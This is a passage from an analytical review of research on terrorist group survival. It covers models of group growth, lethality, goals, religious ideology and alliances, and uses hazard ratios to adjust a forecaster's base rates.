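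No existing dataset has nearly enough detail on group size to adjust properly for size and growth. When Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, looked for group sizes to match with attack records, the best source they found was Big Allied and Dangerous (BAAD), a survey of experts. For each of 381 groups, it estimates only the order of magnitude of the group's largest size between 1998 and 2005.

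### How attacks help groups grow

Clauset and Gleditsch wanted to know how a group's pace of attacks changes as it grows. They compare a terrorist group to a factory that produces political violence and reinvests the proceeds in more capacity. Their model works in four steps:

1. A group starts as one cell of η people, which carries out an attack about every τ days.
2. Each attack brings the group publicity, which attracts ν new members.
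3. The recruits form new cells of η people, so each attack adds g = ν/η cells.
4. Every cell plans its own attacks at the original pace. No single attack takes less time to prepare, but the group attacks more often because its cells work in parallel.

After k attacks the group has about 1 + gk cells, so the typical delay before its next attack is

Δt ≈ τ / (1 + gk)

Once gk is much larger than 1, the delay is close to τ/(gk), so it is roughly proportional to 1/k. Faster recruitment shortens the delays but doesn't change this pattern. Suppose one cell needs 120 days to prepare an attack and each attack brings in enough people for one new cell. The delay would be 60 days after the first attack, 30 after the third and 10 after the eleventh. Membership would grow exponentially over time, because the new cells attract recruits too.

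Clauset and Gleditsch describe their study as covering nearly 400 groups, but their test of the delays between attacks used records for 910 organizations from 1968 to 2008. They assumed that the typical delay after a group's kth attack falls as k^(−β), where β = 1 gives the model's 1/k pattern and β = 0 means no acceleration. They estimated β at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1. The median delay was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth.

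These medians fall more slowly than the estimate suggests. A strict 1/k decline from 124 days would give about 10 days after the twelfth attack and 5 after the twenty-fifth. Delays shorter than a day cannot appear in the records, which explains part of the gap, but the medians are closer to a 1/√k decline, which would give 36 and 25 days. The evidence that delays shorten is much stronger than the evidence for the exact rate.

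Selection may also exaggerate the acceleration. Only groups that carried out at least 25 attacks count toward the later figures, and some of them may have attacked frequently from the start. Clauset and Gleditsch found no group that steadily slowed down, which suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. Al-Qaeda in Iraq was an apparent exception to the slow start, attacking frequently from its first recorded event. It had operated under another name before 2004 and so already had members.

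The model leaves out the state's response and has no way for a group to end, so it doesn't directly predict how long a group will last. But it does suggest why the early period matters. Groups that reached a twelfth attack did so a median of 4.4 years after their first, and many groups end long before that. According to Clauset and Gleditsch, a state can break the cycle only if it limits a group's growth and reduces its size. That is presumably easier when the group has one cell than when it has twenty. Gaibulloev and Sandler likewise advise governments to take new groups seriously before they grow.

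### The assumption that attacks need human labor

The link between a group's size and how often it attacks depends on Clauset and Gleditsch's assumption that "the production of terrorist events cannot be automated." People have to conceive, plan and carry out each attack, so a group needs more members to attack much more often. Better technology and training can save some time, but Clauset and Gleditsch expect these gains to be modest compared with those from adding cells.

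They acknowledge that a group able to automate its attacks could carry out any number of them without growing, much as a fully automated factory needs almost no workers. Membership would then no longer indicate how often the group could attack, and the growth model would not apply. The only possible example they discuss is cyber terrorism. They are unsure how much of the planning and execution computers could do, but they believe it would still require some human labor, though perhaps much less than physical attacks do.

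### Why larger groups kill more people

Clauset and Gleditsch tested whether larger groups, which have more money, weapons and specialists, carry out deadlier attacks. They studied the 80 groups in the BAAD data that had carried out at least two deadly attacks between 1998 and 2005. Groups with shorter delays between attacks and more attacks tended to be larger. After accounting for both, they found no significant relationship between a group's size and the death toll of its worst attack.

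The analysis had to account for the number of attacks because a group that attacks 100 times has more chances of an unusually deadly attack than a group that attacks twice. A second test on 167 groups found a small positive relationship between a group's number of attacks and its worst death toll. Delays explained far more of the variation in the number of attacks than the death toll did. The full model for deadly attacks explained 55 percent of that variation, compared with 52 percent without the death toll and 22 percent without the delays.

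Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that large groups kill more people because they attack more often, and that the death toll of a typical attack depends on neither the group's size nor its experience. A single very deadly attack is therefore weak evidence of a group's size, while a rapid series of attacks is better evidence that the group is large.

### Varied attacks, several bases and attacks abroad

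A forecaster can often observe a group's tactics even when its size is unknown. Gaibulloev and Sandler expected a group that varies its methods to last longer, because the state cannot tell which kind of attack to defend against. They divided attacks into seven types, including bombings, kidnappings, assassinations and skyjackings, and calculated for each group and year

diversity = 1 − Σ (share of each type)²

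A group that only plants bombs scores 0. One that divides its attacks evenly between bombings and kidnappings scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.

In the main models, an increase of 0.11 in this diversity score (one standard deviation) lowered a group's yearly chance of ending by about half a percentage point. The result was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when the models used the previous year's diversity or covered only 1998 to 2007, the years for which RAND recorded domestic as well as transnational attacks. A group needs at least two attacks in a year to score above 0, so the score partly reflects how active the group is.

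The evidence that having bases in several countries helps a group survive is somewhat stronger. About 73 percent of the groups had a base in only one country, and 19 percent had bases in two. Each additional country lowered the yearly chance of ending by about one percentage point. A group with several bases can recruit in more places and move its people and weapons when one government cracks down. Fatah, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine and the Abu Nidal Organization all moved their main bases under such pressure. But the number of bases is a single figure for a group's whole life, so it has the same weakness as peak size, because an older group has had more time to open bases.

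In the draft paper *Live and Let Die*, Kahn found that having several bases was not significantly related to the hazard of any of three kinds of ending: victory or politics, defeat by force, and splintering. Kahn used the 760 groups that Hou and colleagues compiled and modeled each kind of ending separately, treating groups that ended in another way as censored.

Among the tactics that Gaibulloev and Sandler studied, attacks abroad had the largest effect on a group's survival. Between 1998 and 2007, the odds of ending in a given year were four to six times as high for a group whose attacks were all transnational as for one whose attacks were all domestic. They suggest that members risk capture when they cross borders, that they blend in less easily as foreigners, and that their attacks may provoke a powerful state to retaliate.

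Kahn's results cast doubt on that explanation. Groups with a higher share of transnational attacks were more likely to splinter and to end through victory or politics, but not significantly more likely to be defeated by force. If capture and retaliation were the main reasons, defeats should have increased more than the other outcomes. A forecaster can treat a high transnational share as a warning sign without assuming that police or soldiers will end the group.

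In Kahn's models, groups with more varied attacks were less likely to splinter, win, or enter politics, but no less likely to be defeated by force. This doesn't fit well with the idea that variety protects a group by confusing the authorities. Kahn suggests that variety is a sign of a capable organization. Such a group may last longer for reasons unrelated to its tactics, so a forecaster who already knows its size should adjust little, if at all, for variety.

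### Whether killing more people prolongs a group's life

Killing many people can attract recruits and show a government that the group will not give up. It can also drive away supporters and make the government determined to destroy the group. Researchers have found evidence for both effects.

Kahn cites studies by Benjamin Acosta and by Blomberg and colleagues in which highly lethal attacks were associated with longer survival. David Carter likewise found that highly lethal groups were less likely to be eliminated by force. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's main models, however, ten more casualties per attack raised a group's yearly chance of ending by about 0.03 percentage points, a tiny change compared with the average of 6 percent. The effect disappeared when they used the previous year's casualties, and also in the data for 1998 to 2007.

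Kahn argues that groups that kill a moderate number of people are more likely to end than those that kill very few or very many. A government has little reason to negotiate with a group that kills almost nobody, or to hurry to destroy it. As deaths rise, the government becomes more likely to do one or the other. When a group kills very many people, the government no longer trusts it to stop in return for concessions, and the group may have become too strong to defeat.

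To test this, Kahn added up all the deaths each group had caused so far and updated the total every year. The table converts the resulting estimates into hazard ratios, compared with a group that has killed almost nobody:

| Deaths caused so far | Hazard of victory or politics | Hazard of defeat by force |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 46 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 108 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
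| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The hazard of defeat peaks at about 46 deaths and the hazard of victory or politics at about 108. (The draft gives 128 for the second peak, but its coefficients imply 108.) Over 40 years, the estimated chance of ending through victory or politics is 20 percent for the least deadly groups, 36 percent at the peak and 16 percent for the deadliest. For defeat by force, the chances are about 19, 35 and 5 percent. Killing more people thus appears to shorten a group's life at first but lengthen it at very high levels, which could help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

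The curve for defeat is better supported than the curve for victory or politics, which appears only with the running total of deaths. The curve for defeat also appears when Kahn gives older deaths less weight each year and, less clearly, when only a single year's deaths are counted. The results for splintering vary too much between models to support a firm conclusion.

These estimates also exclude groups that became inactive, which is a common way for weak groups to end. Kahn's main models drop them because the dataset defines inactivity as five years without attacks, which necessarily means five years without killings. Many of the least deadly groups probably end this way, so their overall chance of survival is lower than the table suggests.

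Kahn does not control for group size either. Clauset and Gleditsch found that large groups kill more people by attacking more often, and Jones and Libicki found that police almost never end groups with more than 1,000 members. Group size may therefore explain some of the apparent protection that comes with killing thousands of people. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the largest groups in Jones and Libicki's study won relatively often, while Kahn's deadliest groups were the least likely to win or enter politics.

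The studies also measure deadliness differently. Gaibulloev and Sandler used casualties per attack, which is a poor guide to a group's size if Clauset and Gleditsch are right. Kahn's main measure is total deaths, so a new group that kills 100 people in its first attack scores the same as a large, established group that killed 100 over years of small attacks, even though it lacks that group's members and experience. A forecaster should not take the new group's deadliness as a sign that it will last longer, and Kahn's estimates are a reason to raise its hazard of defeat.

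## Adjusting for goals and religious ideology

A new group usually announces its aims long before anyone can count its members, so if aims affected lifespan, a forecaster could use them to adjust the base rate early. Researchers have studied whether lifespan depends on how much change a group seeks and what kind of ideology drives it.

### RAND's six classes of goals

Jones and Libicki scored each group on the breadth of its goals, meaning how much change it wanted, from 0 for the narrowest class to 5 for the broadest. They based the scores on each group's statements and actions.

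| Score | Class | What the group wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | To defend an existing government or border | Ulster Volunteer Force in Northern Ireland |
| 1 | Policy change | To change one or more government policies | Groups that attack to improve the treatment of animals |
| 2 | Territorial change | To found a new state, gain autonomy or join another state | ETA in the Basque Country |
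| 3 | Regime change | To replace a government or end colonial rule | FMLN in El Salvador |
| 4 | Empire | To overthrow several governments and unite their countries | al-Qaeda |
| 5 | Social revolution | To change how individuals live and what they value | Some racist and some Marxist-Leninist groups |

The order is meant to run from demands a government can easily accommodate to demands it can't. In the regression, each step counts the same, so moving from policy change to territorial change matters as much as moving from empire to social revolution. The regression could therefore miss a relationship that existed only at one end of the scale.

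### Goals and the way groups end

The breadth of a group's goals helps predict how it will end. Most of the groups that gave up terrorism for politics wanted policy, territorial or regime change. Groups that wanted an empire or a social revolution seldom moved into politics, and none of them won between 1968 and 2006.

Jones and Libicki explain this mainly by what a government can offer. A government can grant a region autonomy and still keep most of what it values, but it can't give up half of its social order. In Mozambique, the rebel group RENAMO signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in parliament two years later. Colombia's M-19 negotiated a settlement in 1989 and helped draft a new constitution. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) ended its campaign after negotiations produced the Good Friday Agreement in 1998.

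Other groups stopped without any agreement because terrorism did them more harm than good. Jones and Libicki argue that groups with narrow goals are more willing to turn to nonviolence, but a few paragraphs later they write that groups with broad goals are. Their examples support the first claim. France's Totally Anti-War Group, for instance, briefly used terrorism to protest against the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and then returned to peaceful activism.

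### Why narrow goals need not mean a short life

Jones and Libicki found no correlation between the breadth of a group's goals and how long it lasted, even though groups with narrow goals have an additional way to end.

Both results can be true because a group's total hazard is the sum of its hazards for each type of ending. Suppose groups that want autonomy have a 4 percent chance each year of reaching a political settlement and a 4 percent chance of being broken up by police, while groups that want world revolution have a 1 percent chance of settling and a 7 percent chance of being broken up. Both types have a total hazard of about 8 percent a year, so they last equally long on average. But settlements account for half of the endings among autonomy groups and only one in eight among revolutionary groups.

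The evidence for equal lifespans is weak, however, because it comes from RAND's outcome score. That score gives higher values to political endings and victories, which are more common among groups with narrow goals. If these groups had lasted as long as the others, they should have tended to score higher. They didn't, which weakly suggests that they didn't last as long, though the regression may have missed a small difference.

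Goals also vary with group size, which further complicates the comparison. Almost 30 percent of groups with fewer than 100 members wanted only a policy change, compared with fewer than 10 percent of larger groups. About half of the groups with more than 10,000 members wanted regime change. A forecaster who has already adjusted for size should therefore not change the hazard based on a group's goals, but should use them to predict how the group will end.

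### How many religious groups have ended

Jones and Libicki also classified each group by its main motivation as left-wing, right-wing, nationalist or religious. They defined religious groups as those that use terrorism to obey a religious mandate or to force others to follow one. They gave groups with mixed motives a single label. Hamas, for example, counts as nationalist because its fundamental objective is the liberation of Palestine.

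By 2006, 62 percent of all groups had ended, but only 32 percent of religious groups had. The gap between religious and nonreligious groups is even larger, because the 62 percent includes religious groups. If the 45 religious groups that ended were 32 percent of all religious groups, there were about 140 religious groups, and about 71 percent of nonreligious groups had ended.

Religious groups also started later. Their median start year was 1997, compared with 1988 for the others, so the typical religious group had only 9 years in which it could have ended, while the typical nonreligious group had 18. If every group had a 6 percent chance of ending each year, 43 percent would end within 9 years and 67 percent within 18. The difference in start dates alone could therefore produce more than half of the gap.

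Jones and Libicki checked whether age explained the difference by comparing groups that had formed in the same period. In every cohort, religious groups were substantially more likely to still be active, so age can't be the whole explanation. A rough calculation from the median ages gives a yearly hazard of ending of about 4 percent for religious groups and 7 percent for other groups, or a hazard ratio of about 0.6.

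The two kinds of group also ended differently. These are the shares of the 45 religious groups and the 359 others that had ended by 2006:

| How the group ended | Religious groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Splintering | 58% (26) | 31% (110) |
| Policing | 29% (13) | 26% (94) |
| Politics | 7% (3) | 31% (111) |
| Military force | 7% (3) | 5% (17) |
| Victory | 0% (0) | 8% (27) |

More than half of the religious groups that ended did so by splintering, so the end of a religious group is weak evidence that its members have given up violence.

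### Why the regression found no effect of ideology

Jones and Libicki report that religious groups take longer to eliminate, but that ideology doesn't correlate with duration. The outcome score explains part of the apparent contradiction. A religious group that formed in 1997 and was still active in 2006 receives 3 points for its age, doubled to 6. A nationalist group that fought for 16 years and then entered politics receives 4 points plus 2, which is also 6. The two groups count as equally successful in the regression, although one has ended and the other may last for decades.

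The regression also measures how much of the variation between groups a trait explains, and a trait can explain little of that variation even if it has a large effect on the groups that have it. Suppose 22 percent of groups are religious, their hazard is 40 percent lower than that of other groups, and neither hazard changes with age. Religion would then explain only about 5 percent of the variation in lifespan, because lifespans vary so much by chance within each kind of group. The RAND regression's figure of at most 4 percent for any trait other than size therefore doesn't rule out a sizable effect. Jones and Libicki describe the explanatory power of religion and nationalism as modest, which is compatible with a hazard ratio that is useful for forecasting.

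### The survival study of 367 groups

In *Terrorist group survival*, Blomberg, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2011) tested whether ideology predicts survival, using methods designed for duration data. (Blomberg's study with Engel and Sawyer is separate.) They matched the RAND list with the attack records in the GTD and found 367 groups in both, 18 percent of them religious.

The first model estimates each group's total lifespan from conditions at the start of its life. Religious groups lasted about six years longer than left-wing, nationalist or right-wing groups of the same size with similar tactics and home countries. The coefficients imply that a left-wing or nationalist group lasts about 60 percent as long as a comparable religious group, and a right-wing group about half as long.

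They then used a year-by-year model like Gaibulloev and Sandler's, which allowed conditions to change over time. The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios, which compare other groups' odds of ending in a given year with those of religious groups.

| Ideology | Size and tactics only | Country and region added | Decade in place of the group's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
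| Nationalist | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Right-wing | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Much of the initial difference for left-wing groups disappears once the model includes where they were based. The last column also accounts for the decade in which a group was active, which matters because religious groups are mostly recent (Rapoport calls them the fourth wave). In that column, the difference between left-wing and religious groups is only weakly significant.

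A reasonable reading is that religious groups have about half the hazard of nationalist or left-wing ones. The adjustment to the base rate should be slightly smaller, because the base rate already includes religious groups. If they make up about 18 percent of active groups and have half the hazard of the rest, a forecaster would multiply the average hazard by about 0.55 for a religious group and 1.1 for any other.

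These estimates depend partly on the RAND study, because Blomberg and colleagues took the start and end dates, peak sizes and ideologies from the RAND list. Any errors in those data carry over. Matching the two lists also removed groups that appeared in only one, many of which were probably small and obscure. The average group in the sample lasted 12 years, so the results are a better guide to established organizations than to groups known from a single attack.

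The way groups are labeled is another weakness. The sample includes the Moro National Liberation Front in the Philippines and the Pattani United Liberation Organization in Thailand as religious groups, although each fought for the independence of a Muslim minority's homeland. Another researcher might have called them nationalist, as RAND did with Hamas. The sample has fewer than 70 religious groups, so reclassifying several long-lived ones could noticeably change the results.

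There is also little evidence for old groups. Of the 37 groups in the sample that had lasted at least 32 years, 19 were nationalist, 13 were left-wing and only 4 were religious. Few religious groups had formed early enough to reach that age by 2007. The advantage of religious groups comes mostly from their first two decades, and whether it continues after that is unknown.

Other traits also help predict how long religious groups last. When Blomberg and colleagues studied these groups separately, larger ones still lasted longer. Groups that had killed or wounded more people in a year were more likely to end in that year. Twice as many victims went with about 40 percent higher odds of ending, compared with 11 percent in the full sample. Some of this may reflect groups that were destroyed soon after an unusually deadly attack. When the researchers used the previous year's victims instead, the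 link disappeared in the full sample, but the difference between ideologies remained.

### Studies that favor nationalist groups

Phillips describes the statistical results on motivation as mixed. His earlier study of cooperation between groups found that ethnic nationalist groups last longer, while Carter, like Blomberg and colleagues, found that religious groups do.

Phillips also compared first-year failure rates by motivation in the four datasets that record it:

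| Dataset | Left-wing | Ethnic | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 29% | 18% | 27% |
| Vittori | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| Phillips | 33% | 12% | 17% |

Left-wing groups fail most often in all four datasets, while ethnic and religious groups each have the lowest failure rate in two. The ethnic and religious figures in the first row may be reversed. Phillips writes that the difference between left-wing and ethnic groups is small in three of the four datasets, which is true only if those figures are swapped. Religious groups would then have the lowest rate in three datasets, and the first row would agree with the third, which uses the same ideology codes.

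The differences in Vittori's data are too small to mean much, since the sample contains only 100 groups. Phillips found that right-wing groups were especially unlikely to end in their first year, but in the 2011 study they had the highest yearly odds of ending. They may survive their first year and fail soon afterwards, or the few right-wing groups may differ between samples.

A forecaster can be fairly confident that left-wing groups are less durable than religious ones. Nationalist groups are also less durable in some datasets but not in others, so an adjustment for them should be closer to 1 than the odds ratios in the 2011 study.

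### Goals that cannot be bargained away

One explanation for the durability of religious groups is that members who believe God has commanded their goals can't compromise on them to reach a settlement. If this is right, religious groups should rarely enter politics, but the police should catch their members as easily as those of other groups.

The RAND figures fit this well. By 2006, about 2 percent of all religious groups had ended through politics, compared with 22 percent of other groups. Policing had ended 9 percent of religious groups and 19 percent of the others. That is about the difference equally effective policing would produce, since the typical religious group had existed for half as long. Religious groups' lower rates of political settlement and victory account for nearly two-thirds of the gap in the share of groups that had ended.

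But sacred beliefs may not be the reason. Al-Qaeda wants to overthrow several governments and unite their countries in a caliphate, and a secular group with a goal that broad would also struggle to compromise. Governments may also refuse to talk to religious groups because they assume talking is useless. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which the 2011 study classifies as religious, signed a peace agreement with the Philippine government in 2014 and went on to lead an autonomous region. Its central demand was territorial, so a government could meet part of it.

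A forecast should therefore lower the hazard less for a religious group with a limited territorial goal than for one that wants a caliphate. The reduction should come mainly from a lower chance of settlement, since these figures provide no evidence that religious groups are better at evading arrest.

### Stable supporters and successors

Rapoport argued that ethnic terrorist groups are the most durable because their constituencies are the most stable. People remain Basque or Tamil even as political views change, so a nationalist group can keep recruiting from the same families and neighborhoods. Religious communities could provide similar support.

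The first-year failure rates partly support this, since ethnic groups did better than left-wing ones in all four datasets. But in the 2011 study, nationalist and left-wing groups had almost the same odds of ending once the model included their home country and region. Part of the apparent advantage of nationalist groups may therefore come from where they operate. None of these studies measured how stable a group's supporters were, so they test the explanation only indirectly.

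Audrey Cronin argued that left-wing groups were fragile for another reason. Those of the 1970s couldn't state a clear vision of their goals for successors to take over once the first radical leaders were gone. A religious doctrine or a claim to a homeland exists before a group forms, and it outlasts the group's founders.

Left-wing groups already fail more often in their first year, when most groups presumably still have their original leaders, which suggests that leadership succession is not their main problem. Those that get through the early years can also last a long time. The 13 in the 2011 study that had survived at least 32 years include the FARC in Colombia and the New People's Army in the Philippines, both of which had outlasted many of their early members. Succession may still matter for some groups. A better test would compare how often groups of each ideology survive the loss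 of their first leader.

### Groups with an ambiguous ideology

Religious and nationalist groups may also last because outsiders can easily tell what they stand for. A clear identity attracts recruits who agree with one another, while a group that mixes several ideologies may attract people who later quarrel over its direction. On this view, a group with a clear secular ideology should benefit as well.

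Hou and colleagues compiled a list that can be used to check this. Reference works, archives and news outlets give about 68 percent of the listed groups a single ideological label, 29 percent two labels and the rest three. Ambiguity is zero for a group with one label and otherwise depends on the number of labels and how often they occur together. A group that sources call both leftist and Islamic is more ambiguous than one they call leftist and religious but not Islamic.

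Among 474 of these groups active between 1970 and 2016, the more ambiguous ones were more likely to end by defeat, splintering, merger or inactivity. Only the loss of a leader raised this risk more. Ambiguity did not affect a group's chance of entering politics or achieving its goals. Ambiguous groups also killed fewer people.

The comparison accounted for whether a group was nationalist or Islamic as well as for clarity. Nationalist groups were still less likely to collapse, and Islamic groups were still less likely to enter politics, so clarity doesn't fully replace the older explanations. Outsiders also assign the labels, often years after a group forms. If a group's factions are already fighting over its direction, outsiders may give it conflicting labels for that reason, and the ambiguity would then be a symptom of its decline. A forecaster can raise a group's hazard slightly when descriptions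 of it conflict, especially if its own statements conflict too.

### Whether religious groups can win

Jones and Libicki reported that none of the religious groups that ended since 1968 had achieved victory. They used this to argue that al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government was close to zero.

The absence of victories among religious groups does not conclusively show that they win less often than other groups. Only 19 religious groups had ended, excluding those that splintered. If they had won at the same rate as other groups, about two victories would have been expected, with an 11 percent chance of none.

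The statement also left out any group that was still active. The Taliban captured Kabul in 1996 and governed most of Afghanistan until 2001, but they were fighting again in 2006, so their earlier success didn't count as an ending. In the data Blomberg and colleagues used, the Taliban appear as one religious group that had been active for 14 years.

Two later events have made the claim outdated. In August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul as American forces withdrew, and they have governed Afghanistan since. In December 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, led the offensive that drove President Bashar al-Assad from power. HTS announced its dissolution the following month, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president. Under RAND's rules, HTS would count as having ended then, in victory.

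These two cases show that religious groups can win, but not how often, because other religious groups have also ended since 2006. Both winners were large insurgent forces, the kind of group that won most often in the RAND data, and both sought power in a single country. The predecessor of HTS broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and concentrated on Syria. Al-Qaeda, whose goals are much broader, has still not overthrown a government, which suggests that broad goals are a greater obstacle to a religious group's victory than its religion.

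## Adjusting for allies and rivals

The Nusra Front, the al-Qaeda branch from which HTS grew, had both allies and enemies among Syria's armed groups. Cooperating with more moderate rebels gave it access to weapons they had received from Western governments. It fought Islamic State and the Lebanese Shia group Hezbollah, and killed a Hezbollah leader with a car bomb in Lebanon. Phillips (2018), in *Terrorist Group Survival as a Measure of Effectiveness*, notes that almost half of all terrorist groups have cooperated with another group at some point, and that violent rivalries are also common. Researchers largely agree that groups with allies last longer, but they disagree about how rivals affect survival.

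### What allies provide

Allies may train together, share weapons, money or members, let each other use territory as a safe haven, or carry out joint attacks. Assaf Moghadam, who studies cooperation among militants, ranks it in four degrees, from loosest to closest: transactions, tactical cooperation, strategic partnerships and mergers. After a merger, one of the two groups usually disappears from the data, so the closest form of cooperation can look like the end of a group.

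A group that can get what it lacks from allies has less need to recruit and raise money for itself. When Lashkar-e-Taiba wanted to attack more often in India's main cities, it teamed up with groups that already operated there instead of recruiting new members and building its own supply network. Loyalist groups in Northern Ireland ordered arms from abroad together, which was probably easier than each finding its own dealer.

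Allies can also help a group attack targets it could not easily reach alone. In June 2014, ten members of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan attacked Karachi's international airport and killed dozens of people. The Pakistani Taliban helped plan the attack and provided a local support network. The IRA used its links with the Red Army Faction, a left-wing group in West Germany, to kill off-duty British soldiers there. Phillips argues that such attacks bring publicity, which attracts recruits and donations and so helps the group survive.

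### What allies cost

Bacon (2017), in *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances*, argues that terrorist groups looking for allies outside their own conflict struggle to make believable promises because no third party, such as a court, enforces them. They have to rely on reputation and on the "shadow of the future", the expectation that cheating now will lose them cooperation later. That expectation is weak if either group may not exist next year. Groups therefore probably prefer partners that look likely to last, in which case having allies is partly a sign of durability and not only a cause of it.

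Alliances also carry a risk of infiltration, because an informer in one group may learn the names, routes and hiding places of its partners. If each ally has a 5 percent chance per year of an infiltration that also exposes the group, a group with four allies faces a yearly risk of about 19 percent, however careful it is itself.

A group can also come to depend on an ally for money or training and have no replacement if the ally withdraws. The ally may also become a competitor. Allies are not necessary for long survival, since Peru's Shining Path avoided cooperating with other groups and still lasted for decades.

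### Phillips's study of alliances

Phillips (2014), in *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity*, tested whether the benefits of cooperation outweigh its drawbacks, using global data on groups active between 1987 and 2005. He counted each group's cooperative relationships and also measured how well connected its partners were. On the second measure, a group with two allies that each have ten other allies scores higher than one whose two allies have no others.

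Groups with more relationships lasted longer, and the number of relationships mattered more than who the partners were. The link remained after Phillips accounted for each group's size, main motivation and home country's traits. Size could otherwise explain the link, because large groups last longer and presumably make more attractive partners.

*How Terrorist Organizations Survive* (Phillips 2012), a doctoral dissertation covering the same years, found that allies made the most difference to survival in states where groups should find it hardest to operate, which are more capable and less democratic ones. Its models let the effect of an ally vary with the state's capabilities and type of government, first separately and then together. Allies may add little in weak states because groups there can find recruits and weapons by themselves. Where the police are effective, or the government can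 repress whole communities, an ally may be the only source of supplies.

Even if allies help groups more in strong states, groups with allies may still last longer in weak ones. Suppose an ally cuts a group's chance of ending each year from 16 to 10 percent in a strong state, and from 5 to 4.5 percent in a weak one. The group in the strong state benefits far more from its ally but is still more than twice as likely to end each year.

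As with size, long life could explain why some groups have more allies, because older groups have had more time to find partners. Phillips reports that many groups form ties while they are young, and that his analysis doesn't support the idea that old groups simply collect more allies. Researchers can also help address this problem by counting allies year by year and comparing groups of the same age, which have had equal time to find them.

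### How much each ally helps

*No Time to Die* (Kahn 2025) used yearly counts of this kind for 652 groups between 1970 and 2016. The groups come from Hou and colleagues' list, and the alliance records come mainly from a dataset on relationships between militant groups. Kahn counted partners that shared money, weapons, training, territory or members, or that planned or carried out attacks together. He did not count statements of support or pledges of allegiance.

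Earlier studies had treated groups as independent, even though alliances connect them. Kahn's main model jointly estimates how alliances form and dissolve from year to year and how a group's number of allies affects its hazard. It simulates the changes between two years as a series of steps, each of which can add or remove one alliance. Kahn ran the model separately for three periods. The table shows the estimates converted to hazard ratios, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

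| Period | Groups | Hazard ratio for each additional ally | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1985 | 203 | 0.66 | 0.49–0.89 |
| 1985–2000 | 313 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| 2000–2016 | 482 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.92 |

Each additional ally was associated with a 17 to 34 percent lower hazard. Allies seem to have helped most in the earliest period, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

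The same model also estimates how a group's age affects its chance of forming or keeping alliances. Two groups were 2.3 to 2.7 times as likely to form or keep an alliance if they were in the same region. Groups also tended to ally with their allies' allies. Age made almost no difference. By the largest estimate, a group 20 years older than another was only about 10 percent more likely to form or keep a given alliance, and that estimate was not statistically different from zero. This supports Phillips's conclusion with different data and a different method.

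In a second set of models, Kahn estimated survival time directly. Each additional ally lengthened it by 29 percent, and the number of allies fitted the data better than two measures that also reflected the allies' own connections. That again agrees with Phillips. But Daniel Milton and Bryan Price found in 2020 that allies' own connections do matter, so some allies may help a group survive more than others.

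Kahn's figures probably overstate how much allies protect a group. Neither set of models controls for membership, so some of the apparent effect of allies may be due to group size. Partners may also abandon a group that is visibly collapsing, and its lack of allies in its last year would then appear in the model as a cause of its end when it was a result. Journalists and researchers also know less about obscure groups, so the records probably miss more of their alliances.

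The hazard ratio of 0.83 per ally can't apply to every additional ally. The best-connected group in the data had 39 allies in one year. At that ratio, its hazard would be less than a thousandth of the hazard for a group with no allies, which is not believable. The first few allies presumably help much more than the thirtieth.

As with religious groups, the base rate already includes groups with allies. In Kahn's data the median group had one ally in a given year, so one ally is a reasonable benchmark. The table gives the hazard multiplier for other numbers of allies, first using Kahn's ratio for 1985 to 2000 and then using a weaker ratio of 0.91, the square root of 0.83, because Kahn's ratio probably overstates the effect.

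| Number of allies | Ratio of 0.83 per ally | Ratio of 0.91 per ally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The weaker ratio is the better choice if the forecast already adjusts for size. Phillips's findings justify moving some way toward the stronger ratio if the group operates in a capable or authoritarian state.

### When a partner ends

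If losing an ally reverses the benefit of having one, a ratio of 0.83 implies that a group's hazard rises by about 20 percent when an ally ends. The true effect could be larger, since police who break up one group may find evidence that leads them to its allies. It could also be smaller, because the surviving group may take over its ally's members and weapons. Kahn's model can't distinguish these possibilities because it removes a group from the network once the group ends and doesn't test whether that makes its allies more likely to end.

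Choi, Choi and Yang (2024), in *Longevity of Partnering Terrorist Organization*, studied this question using attacks in the GTD from 2001 to 2016. They used generalized estimating equations, a regression method for observations that are related to one another, and compared what happened to the remaining groups after a partner disbanded. The results depended on ideology and on the governments involved:

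- After a religious partner ended, the remaining groups had a better chance of survival than groups in partnerships with other ideologies.
- When both groups were based in democracies and one disbanded, the other was more likely to disband too.
- When the partners lived under different types of government, the remaining group was less likely to disband than when both lived under the same type.

The first result may reflect how often religious groups end by splintering, since members who are still fighting may then join the group's former partner. When a left-wing group ends because its members are in prison, they cannot join its partner.

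The results for types of government are harder to interpret, because partners can fail together without either causing the other's failure. Two left-wing groups in neighboring democracies may both lose supporters as their ideology becomes less popular, or both be broken up by police forces that have adopted the same methods. Partners under different types of government have fewer such causes in common. To tell whether failure spreads between partners or has a shared cause, researchers would need to study groups that ended for a purely local reason, such as a chance arrest, and check whether their allies then failed more often than similar groups nearby.

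Until someone does this, forecasters should moderately raise their estimate of a group's hazard when a close partner ends. The increase should be larger if both groups operate in democracies, and smaller if the partner was religious and its members are still at large.

### How a rival could lengthen a group's life

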